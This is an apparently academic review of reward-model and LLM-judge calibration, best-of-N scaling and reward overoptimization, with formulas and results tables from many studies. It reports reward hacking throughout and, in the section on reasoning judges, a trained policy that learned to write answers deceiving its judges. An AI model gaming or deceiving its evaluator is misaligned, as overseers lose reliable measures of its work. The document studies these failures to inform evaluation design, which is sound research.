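Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze high scores directly in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer in the sample beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 improves accuracy on a problem if a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random wrong one, which is the same as an AUROC above 0.5 on that problem. At very large N, only the extreme upper ends of the two score distributions matter, and these barely affect AUROC.

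Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions. If correct answers have the higher mean, accuracy rises at first. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, their highest scores eventually overtake, and accuracy falls towards zero. The overtaking happens at roughly

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. In this case, the share of correct answers among outputs with a given score declines at the top of the scale. No relabelling that keeps the scores in order can calibrate such an evaluator, because calibrated scores would have to reverse the order of the top outputs.

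The formula is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Yano and colleagues report average score statistics for several reward models. For RAMO, a reward model tested on school math problems, the mean scores are −2.8 for correct answers and −4 for wrong ones, with variances of 0.49 and 1.4, which puts N* at about 22. For a small model from the Skywork series, tested on harder problems with a weaker base policy, the means are −0.93 and −4.2 and the variances 9.6 and 11, which puts N* above 10^48. Wrong answers have the wider spread in both cases, but only with RAMO is N* small enough for anyone to observe the fall. These statistics are averages over many problems, and real scores aren't exactly normal, so N* gives only a rough idea of where the fall would begin.

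As N grows, true quality under best-of-N can change direction more than once. Suppose the top 0.01% of outputs by score are correct, the next 1% are wrong, the next 10% are correct, and 40% of the rest are correct. Accuracy rises to about 76% at N = 20, drops to 5.5% at N = 500, and reaches 99% at N = 50,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that quality changes direction at most once as N grows, for any bounded true reward. This example shows that the theorem is stated too broadly. Its conclusion is guaranteed if quality, plotted against score, changes direction at most once. Without that condition, a good result at one N is weak evidence about results at a much larger N.

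### Measured curves

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, introduced known errors into an evaluator that helped choose a simulated robot's movements. The policy proposed N short sequences of movements, the evaluator used a physics simulator to predict the result of each, and the robot carried out the one that scored best for progress and safety. The researchers distorted the evaluator's predictions, for example by exaggerating how strongly the robot's arm would respond, and used the undistorted simulator to score every chosen action accurately.

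In the hardest group of tasks involving human safety, the robot finished safely in 82% of trials at N = 30 but 70% at N = 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the drop could partly be chance, and Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of distortion, raising N from 1 to 75 still increased safe completion, from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate evaluator raised it to 49.8%, so the distortions removed about half the gain.

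The individual decisions give clearer evidence of the mechanism. For one kind of distortion, the researchers reused the same sets of candidates and always picked the most promising action that the evaluator predicted to be safe. The number of chosen actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. This 70% increase, for a fifteenfold increase in N, is far below the worst case that the N-fold limit allows.

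For language models, Huang and colleagues took four reward models and measured best-of-N at N = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With the smallest reward model, OASST, accuracy first rose with N and then fell below that of the base policy. The table gives the relative change in accuracy at N = 8,192, compared with a single answer from the base policy:

| Base policy | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
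|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |

With the two strongest reward models, selecting from as many as 8,192 candidates still gave a large improvement. The score distributions for one sample problem suggest why. ArmoRM made errors on that problem, but it gave at least one correct answer a higher score than any wrong answer, so a large enough sample leads to a correct choice.

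Yano and colleagues tested newer reward models on a larger collection, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and base policy. The problems cover math, formal proofs and programming. The table shows accuracy for two of the reward models, over all cases and over the cases where reward hacking occurred:

| | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (8B), all cases | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
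| Skywork (8B), hacking cases | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI (8B), all cases | 31.5% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| Allen AI (8B), hacking cases | 19.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192, which is far more candidates than most applications could practically generate. Yet in 71% of cases, Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had a higher mean score and wrong answers had a wider spread, a combination that should eventually make accuracy fall. On most problems, then, the decline either starts beyond the largest N they tested or doesn't start where the normal model predicts.

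The sharp drop in accuracy on the hacking cases calls for caution, because those cases were selected for falling accuracy. Samples of 8,192 also use up much of a pool of 10,000, so the result for each problem depends heavily on its single highest-scoring answer. Still, a developer who looked only at Skywork's average accuracy would choose the largest N available, which would cut accuracy on the hacking cases from 16% to 5%.

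## Why a judge calibrated across prompts can misrank answers within one

Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same problem, but developers usually measure calibration on answers to many problems pooled together. A judge can be perfectly calibrated on the pooled answers and still rank worse answers above better ones on every problem.

### One score, two kinds of problem

Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, half of the base policy's answers score 0.9 and half score 0.6. On hard problems, half score 0.6 and half score 0.3. Of the answers scoring 0.6, 80% are correct on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, which makes 60% overall. Suppose also that 90% of the answers scoring 0.9 and 30% of those scoring 0.3 are correct. The judge is then exactly calibrated on all the answers pooled together.

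Under best-of-N with N = 8, an answer scoring 0.6 wins on an easy problem only if all eight answers score 0.6, which happens in 1 in 256 easy problems. On a hard problem, 0.6 is the top score, and an answer with that score wins in 255 cases out of 256. Nearly all the winners scoring 0.6 therefore come from hard problems, and only about 40% of them are correct. Even with N = 2, only 50% are correct. Winning with a 0.6 is evidence that the problem is hard, so in terms of the covariance condition, survival among answers scoring 0.6 is correlated with being wrong.

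Across all problems, the winners at N = 8 have an average score of 0.75, but 65% are correct. The judge overrates them, but selection still helps, since a random answer is correct only 60% of the time.

Another judge, also exactly calibrated on the pool, makes selection harmful:

| Problems | Score | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 25% | 80% |
| Easy | 0.5 | 25% | 90% |
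| Hard | 0.5 | 25% | 10% |
| Hard | 0.2 | 25% | 20% |

This judge's pooled AUROC is 0.73, about the same as the three-score judge's. But on every problem the lower-scoring answers are better, so accuracy falls from 50% towards 45% as N grows. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds across pooled groups reverses inside each group. The earlier result that selecting by calibrated scores can't lower average quality still holds, because it applies to candidates drawn from the whole pool, and here they all come from one problem.

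Calibration within each prompt would be enough:

E[Y | S = s, prompt = x] = s.

A judge with this property meets both requirements for a safe target under best-of-N. Testing for the property directly requires many labelled answers to every prompt. An easier check is to group the prompts by how often the base policy answers them correctly, then test calibration within each group. Both of the judges above would fail this check.

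But a judge can be calibrated within each prompt and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. A judge that scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of each kind, its pooled AUROC is 0.95 and its Brier score is about 0.05, so it does very well even on the two measures that exposed the constant judge. Yet it gives every answer to a given question the same score, so best-of-N and GRPO can't use it to favor right answers over wrong ones.

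A judge can also rank answers well without being calibrated. The earlier judge gave correct answers 1.0 and wrong ones 0.5, which ranks them correctly but overstates the wrong answers' chance of being right. An optimization target therefore needs both calibrated scores and discrimination within a prompt, and a developer has to test for each separately.

### How much a real judge recovers

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured the gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Llama models. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The dataset came with a reference score for each answer, which Landesberg used as true quality.

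Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. To isolate the ranking within prompts, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the within-prompt part contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts received good answers, which doesn't help choose among the answers to one prompt.

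Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the judge's improvement over random choice divided by the improvement a perfect choice would bring. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best of the four answers on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, and when the top answers tie, the choice between them is random. To find out whether the judge could distinguish such answers, Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs and asked which answer was better. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge nearly always chose one answer and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect differences that didn't show up in its separate scores.

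The 61.2% overstates what pairwise judging would achieve in normal use, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Results for best-of-4 conflict. On 3,741 prompts where the judge had compared only some of the pairs, pairwise judging recovered 51.3% and separate scores 20.7%. But in smaller tests where the judge compared every pair, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores, recovering 12.3% against their 26.2% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against their 79.8% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The same model's separate scores recovered 21% in one test and 80% in another, so a single recovery figure is a poor guide to other prompts and candidates.

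Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recalibrating the judges with isotonic regression raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average. It barely changed recovery (−0.3 percentage points) because isotonic regression keeps the scores in order.

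Overall correlation does better in the table than Landesberg's argument suggests. It puts the five judges in exactly the order of their recovery, while within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. When every judge scores the same answers, overall correlation may be good enough for choosing between judges. But it is a poor guide to how much selection will gain, because it depends so much on the test set. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the main benchmark raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling apart the other four answers to each prompt.

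The reference scores are also noisy. Answers to the same prompt differ less than answers to different prompts, so this noise lowers the within-prompt correlation more than the overall one, and the judge may rank answers to the same prompt better than 0.27 suggests. A test on 512 math problems, with 32 answers each, avoids this noise because each problem has a definite right answer. The overall correlation there was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The two correlations were closer in this test because 70% of the variance in correctness was between answers to the same problem. Recovery was still low, so noisy reference scores can't fully explain low recovery.

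### When the best-calibrated score is the least useful

Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same split when models rated their own answers. Nine models answered questions from four benchmarks up to 30 times each, and the researchers scored the confidence of each answer in four ways. They then used these scores to weight a vote among the answers to each question, and measured how many fewer answers the weighted vote needed to match the accuracy of an unweighted one. Within-question discrimination resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question.

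| Confidence score | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model gives to stating 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The researchers rescaled each score before measuring its expected calibration error (ECE). The method with by far the lowest ECE was barely better than chance at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, and it saved the fewest answers. Within-question discrimination ranked all four methods correctly.

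Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested a related signal, certainty, which is how concentrated a model's probabilities are on its preferred next words. On hard math and science questions, in all 20 combinations of five models and four ways of computing certainty, it distinguished easier from harder questions better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question at close to chance. Much of the information about difficulty was present early in the response. Some training methods reward a model for certainty, and they depend on its weaker ability to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

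### Which offline tests predict the result of optimization

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. Because accuracy compares answers to the same prompt, it should predict the results of optimization better than a measure pooled across prompts does.

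Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that a reward model's accuracy partly predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different fractions of the labels flipped. Each model in turn defined true quality, and the others served as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. On math prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-N but only 0.15 for PPO.

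Random label flips probably make prediction easier than it is in practice, where reward models differ in training data and design and can share systematic errors. For reward models in general, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites correlations of −0.4 to 0.4 between RewardBench-style tests and best-of-N results.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked what a better test would look like. They first defined a degree of overoptimization, γ. For best-of-N with N up to 1,024, they fitted one curve f to the true quality of the selected answers and another curve g to their proxy reward. Both are functions of x, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Then

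γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx.

γ is 0 if the score and true quality rise together. It therefore roughly measures whether scores keep reflecting true quality as selection gets stronger, which is the first requirement for a safe target. Among 14 reward models used for math, γ was closely related to the accuracy achieved with best-of-64 and with PPO. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicts it and needs less data.

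They compared 16 test designs. Each math pair in RewardBench has a correct solution written by a person and a wrong one from a version of GPT-4. Scores on such pairs explained only 3% of the variance in γ for one of the two base policies, while tests with three correct and three wrong answers, written by a variety of models, explained 94%. One reason is that the paired solutions differed in style. The human ones averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the math. Using several answers also makes the test more like best-of-N. Wen and colleagues likewise found that more answers per prompt improved prediction.

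With only 14 reward models, the best of 16 designs will look somewhat better than it is. Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing a benchmark solely because it matches γ. One design explained nearly 90% of the variance in γ but 74% of the variance in PPO results, where another explained over 83%.

Ranking tests also don't measure the distance between scores, which affects reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal for best-of-N, but prove that it can make policy-gradient training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. In their experiment, they squeezed together the scores of the reward that defined true quality, without changing their order. Over six passes through the training prompts, true quality rose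 much more slowly with this perfect ranker than with reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. With longer training, the less accurate models stop improving true quality sooner and may begin to reduce it.

Calibrating an overconfident judge usually pulls its scores closer together. Halving every score, as in the optimizer's-curse example, divides the variance by four. Versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores cancel this uniform compression, but other algorithms may learn more slowly from the calibrated judge.

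Some errors barely affect training, and a few help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that an answer scoring below the policy's average generally becomes less likely whatever its exact score, so misranking two such answers does little damage. A truthful score can also slow training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more common answer 0.8, and all others −1. Training on the true rewards concentrated the policy on the mediocre answer, then stalled. When the researchers falsely gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

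Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes among below-average answers. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Like Razin and colleagues, they used another reward model to define true quality, so the results measure agreement with that model, not with human preferences.

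For judges that write out their reasons, checking those reasons may help. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between the accuracy of such judges' verdicts and the performance of policies trained with them. A score that also accounted for the judges' reasons had a correlation of 0.95. However, the judges' accuracy varied only between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely.

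The sharpest reversal comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study by researchers at Meta and Yale. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, defined true quality, and smaller judges learned to imitate its scores. Some of them reasoned before scoring and others scored directly. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the large model on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement, and then trained policies against it:

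| Judge | Agreement | Large model's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, scores directly with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasons, trained without the large model's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasons, trained on the large model's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |

The judge with the lowest agreement produced the policies that the large model rated highest, and the two judges with almost equal agreement had opposite results. The researchers read the outputs of the most successful policy and found that it had learned to write answers that deceive judges, including the large model. The fixed test set could not have revealed this weakness, because its answers came from other models that had not been trained against the judge.

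## What changes when training moves the policy to new outputs

Best-of-N can only return answers sampled from the base policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so an answer that the base policy almost never produced can become the usual one. The damage is then no longer limited to a fixed multiple of the calibration error on base outputs, whereas best-of-N limits it to N × ECE. Training can also change the mix of answers that receive a given score, so answers scored 0.9 may no longer be correct 90% of the time, even though the judge is the same.

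### How training reaches answers that sampling misses

Suppose a judge adds 0.01 to the score for every superfluous paragraph presented as a double-check of the result. The base policy adds one such paragraph with probability 10%, and after each one it adds another with probability 10%. The probability that an answer has at least ten is 10^-10, and the best of 1,000 samples usually has about three. Training can reach ten gradually because answers with one or two of these paragraphs score above their group's average, so early updates make them more likely. Once the policy adds each further paragraph with probability 50%, about one answer in 1,000 has at least ten, and later updates can reinforce those answers.

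Such answers were never strictly impossible. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a language model normally gives every finite text some positive probability, so training mostly brings within practical reach what was already possible in principle. The practical difference is still enormous. For a single prompt,

average of (S − Y) over the trained policy's answers = average of w · (S − Y) over the base policy's answers,

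where w is the density ratio. Best-of-N keeps w at or below N. In the example, w for the ten-paragraph answers has already reached about ten million, and nothing in the training algorithm fixes a ceiling in advance.

Limiting the KL divergence limits the overstatement only weakly. If all the errors S − Y lie in an interval of width W, the average overstatement can change by at most W·√(KL/2), which Wahi derives from a standard inequality between distances. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers that are right or wrong, W can be 2. The bound then reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 0.5, which best-of-4 can already produce. At that point the bound is uninformative, because no overstatement can exceed 1.

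The distance between the old and new policies also doesn't show whether training moved probability toward outputs the judge overrates. Wahi imagines three equally likely outputs, all worthless, of which the judge overrates only the second. Moving most of the probability to the first output gives a KL divergence of 0.28 and reduces the average overstatement. Raising the second output's probability from 33% to 40% gives a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the average overstatement.

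For the same reason, training isn't always more dangerous than best-of-N. How far each method is pushed matters as much as which method is used. In another of Wahi's examples, the top-scoring output has a base probability of 0.5% and a true quality of 0.1. Best-of-N raises average quality from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it to nearly 0.1 by N = 4,096. The average quality of a policy optimized with a KL penalty peaks at 0.67 and falls only to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried.

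### When a score of 0.9 stops meaning 90%

On a single prompt, best-of-N selects by score alone, so it doesn't change the mix of good and bad answers at each score. Training can. The covariance condition for selection carries over if the density ratio w replaces survival:

E_trained[Y | S] = E[Y | S] + Cov(Y, w | S) / E[w | S],

with all averages on the right taken over the base policy's answers. A calibrated judge stays calibrated if, among answers with the same score, the ones that became more common are neither better nor worse than the rest.

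Parameter updates don't guarantee that. An update that makes one answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely, including answers to other problems. A stock phrase is probably easier to learn than correct reasoning. In the earlier example of polished errors, accuracy among answers scoring 0.9 fell from 90% to 47% once those errors became ten times as common.

In one idealized case, training cannot break the judge's calibration. For a single prompt, the policy that exactly maximizes S − λ·KL multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(S/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Answers with the same score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so a judge that was exactly calibrated within the prompt remains so. The policy's average quality then equals its average score, which rises as λ falls. With this judge and optimizer, the score would meet both requirements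 for a safe target, however weak the penalty.

A tiny calibration error is enough to spoil this result. Take the earlier judge that is exactly calibrated except for one output in a thousand, which is worthless but scores 0.99. A tenth of the other outputs score 0.9 and the rest score 0.4. The exact optimum for each λ is as follows:

| λ | Share of worthless outputs | Average score | Average quality |
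|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| 0.05 | 5.7% | 0.905 | 0.848 |
| 0.02 | 47.4% | 0.943 | 0.473 |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 100.0% | 0.990 | 0.000 |

The ECE on base outputs is 0.001 throughout. At λ = 0.001, the value in Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, the optimal policy would mostly produce the worthless outputs even if their base probability were 10^-39, because a 0.09 lead in score multiplies their relative probability by e^90. A few hundred training steps won't reach an output that rare unless a gradual path leads there, as with the extra paragraphs. The table therefore shows what the objective favours, and a real run may stop well short of it.

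### Low error on the data, high regret after optimization

Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They consider a learned reward whose average absolute error on a data distribution is at most ε, measured as a fraction of the true reward's range. An optimizer then finds a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Regret is how much less true reward this policy gets than the best policy, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1.

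The negative result requires a policy that has regret of at least L and whose outputs have a total probability below ε in the data. If such a policy exists, there is a learned reward that has an average error below ε and makes this bad policy optimal. That learned reward matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's outputs, which all get the maximum reward. The errors occur only on those outputs, whose total probability is below ε, so the average error is below ε too.

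For the math judge, suppose 0.5% of the base policy's answers to a problem end with a certain kind of wrong result. A judge that scores these answers 1 and is right about everything else has an average error of 0.005 on the base policy's answers. A policy that writes only these wrong answers gets a perfect score and is never correct. Correct answers also score 1, but if the judge scored them very slightly lower, the wrong answers would score highest and the average error would barely change.

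Fluri and colleagues also show that if the data give every possible output some probability, then for any regret L there is an average error ε small enough to guarantee less regret than L. But an average error of ε still allows an error of up to ε/q on an output with probability q. To limit the error to 0.1 on an output with probability 10^-10, the average error would have to be below 10^-11. Most long texts have probabilities far below 10^-10, so no test set could establish that the average error is low enough for them. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures persist when training penalizes distance from a reference policy.

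*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* helps explain why KL penalties don't suffice. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measure how well the data cover a policy by the average density ratio over that policy's own outputs, the same coverage coefficient that appeared in the regret theorems for best-of-N. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so a rare but extreme shift barely increases it. If a policy writes a particular answer 1% of the time and the base policy does so with probability 10^-9, the KL divergence is only about 0.15, but the coverage coefficient is about 100,000. Guarantees for an optimizer that uses the learned reward without adjustment depend on the worst coverage among all the policies it might choose, whereas an optimizer that discounts poorly covered outputs needs good coverage only of the policy it is trying to match.

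### When a KL penalty is enough

Whether a KL penalty can contain errors also depends on how extreme they get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as true quality plus an error X and allow both to be unbounded. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential: for every t > 0, e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

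If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that average score within that divergence. The proof makes scores above a threshold t occur with probability c/t. These outputs add at least about c to the average score, since each scores more than t. As t rises, they become rarer, and the KL cost falls to zero. The following table shows the cost of adding at least 10 to the average score, for a heavy tail in which a score exceeds t with probability 1/t² and for a light tail in which it does so with probability e^(−t):

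| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, producing a vastly overrated output very rarely is the way to raise the average score with the least change from the base policy. Because the policy hardly changes, average true quality hardly changes either, provided that true quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the average score can rise without limit while average quality stays at the base policy's level.

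Light-tailed errors make a better guarantee possible. If error and true quality are independent, both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. An inequality in Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests why the tail matters. For any a > 0, the trained policy's average absolute error h is at most

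(1/a) · [KL + log E(e^(a·h))],

where the expectation covers the base policy's outputs. With heavy-tailed errors, that expectation is infinite for every a, so a small KL divergence guarantees nothing.

The heavy-tail result shows only that bad policies with high scores exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether a run reaches one depends on training dynamics, and that the score and the KL divergence may instead grow together. Their light-tail guarantee assumes independence, which seems to fail in practice. It must fail for a judge with scores from 0 to 1, because such a judge can only err by scoring correct answers too low or wrong answers too high.

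Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out catastrophic Goodhart. This gives scores that behave like probabilities an advantage over raw rewards with no upper limit. But the judge in the table of λ values had bounded scores, and optimizing for them still drove quality to zero, so the more ordinary failure can still occur without heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail the scores have in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

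Sampling can't reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary texts, but its probability under the Llama model was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only 0.02 in average score. For these two models, an explicit KL penalty would therefore discourage that exploit. However, this is only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors, because the researchers studied the tails of the scores. Another search method might also find more probable exploits.

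### Calibrated models that promise false gains

Statisticians and economists have met the same problem in decisions about people. An organization fits a model that predicts how each option would turn out for each person, chooses the options with the best predictions, and then reports those predictions as the expected benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identified 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimized decisions this way, 53 of which used a model to evaluate the result. Common defences are that the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, or that a second model, fitted to separate data, evaluated the result. The last of these, sample splitting, removes the ordinary optimizer's curse, in which random noise determines which option looks best.

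Bastani and colleagues construct cases where none of these defences works. In one, the outcome of a treatment rises linearly from 0 at a dose of 0 to 1 at a dose of 0.98, then falls linearly to 0 at the full dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly assigned doses fits a straight line through the origin. Its slope is 0.99 and its mean squared error is 0.007. The analyst would choose the full dose based on this line and expect an outcome of 0.99, but the true outcome is 0. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction.

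The line isn't exactly calibrated. Its ECE is about 0.024, not far above that of the advertising model before filtering. Each dose has its own prediction, so exact calibration would require matching the true curve. But moving the peak closer to the full dose makes the ECE arbitrarily small while the false promise approaches 1. The example therefore counts against relying on near-perfect calibration, which is the only kind anyone can demonstrate with data.

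A richer model doesn't necessarily help. In the second construction, almost all past refugees went to city B and very few to city A. A refugee's outcome is b·x in either city, where x is a personal characteristic and b is a positive constant. The data barely distinguish a general effect of x from an effect that exists only in city B. Ridge regression, a method that keeps coefficients small to avoid overfitting, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. It correctly predicts b·x for city B but predicts half of that for city A. The optimizer sends everyone with a negative x to city A, where their predicted disadvantage is half as large. If x is standard normal, the predicted gain is about 0.2·b, but the true gain is zero. Regression on a second sample splits the effect the same way, so sample splitting doesn't remove the error.

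Bastani and colleagues then ran a realistic simulation of refugee placement, based on published US data. Earlier studies had used models to estimate that matching refugees to locations better would raise employment by 22% to 75%. In the simulation, each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal component and a location component. Some refugees had better prospects and some of the 43 locations had more jobs, but no refugee was especially suited to any location. With every location filled to capacity, no assignment could raise expected employment.

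The researchers trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees, used each to place 1,000 new ones, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. All three predicted gains that didn't exist. Gradient-boosted trees, the method used in one of the earlier studies, predicted the largest gains, around 60%. An estimate that used only refugees whose actual location matched the proposed one was unbiased, but too noisy to show that the predicted gains were false.

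Evaluating with models fitted to resampled versions of the training data removed most of the false gain for random forests, reduced it for boosted trees and didn't reduce it for a regularized regression. Resampled data overlap with the original, so this part of the simulation doesn't test strict sample splitting, and the case against splitting rests on the constructions. The simulation also doesn't show that real placement programmes fail. When Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the researchers who ran one earlier study responded with new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model, and these supported real gains.

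In the language-model case, the judge replaces the predictive model, and the base policy's answers replace past placements. A second judge fitted to the same kind of answers may share the first one's errors on new outputs, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that training worked. Unlike a resettlement agency, developers can generate new answers from the trained policy and check them, at least where a reference answer exists.

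### Measurements of overoptimization

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judgment with a large "gold" reward model so that they could measure true quality cheaply. The gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

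best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes.

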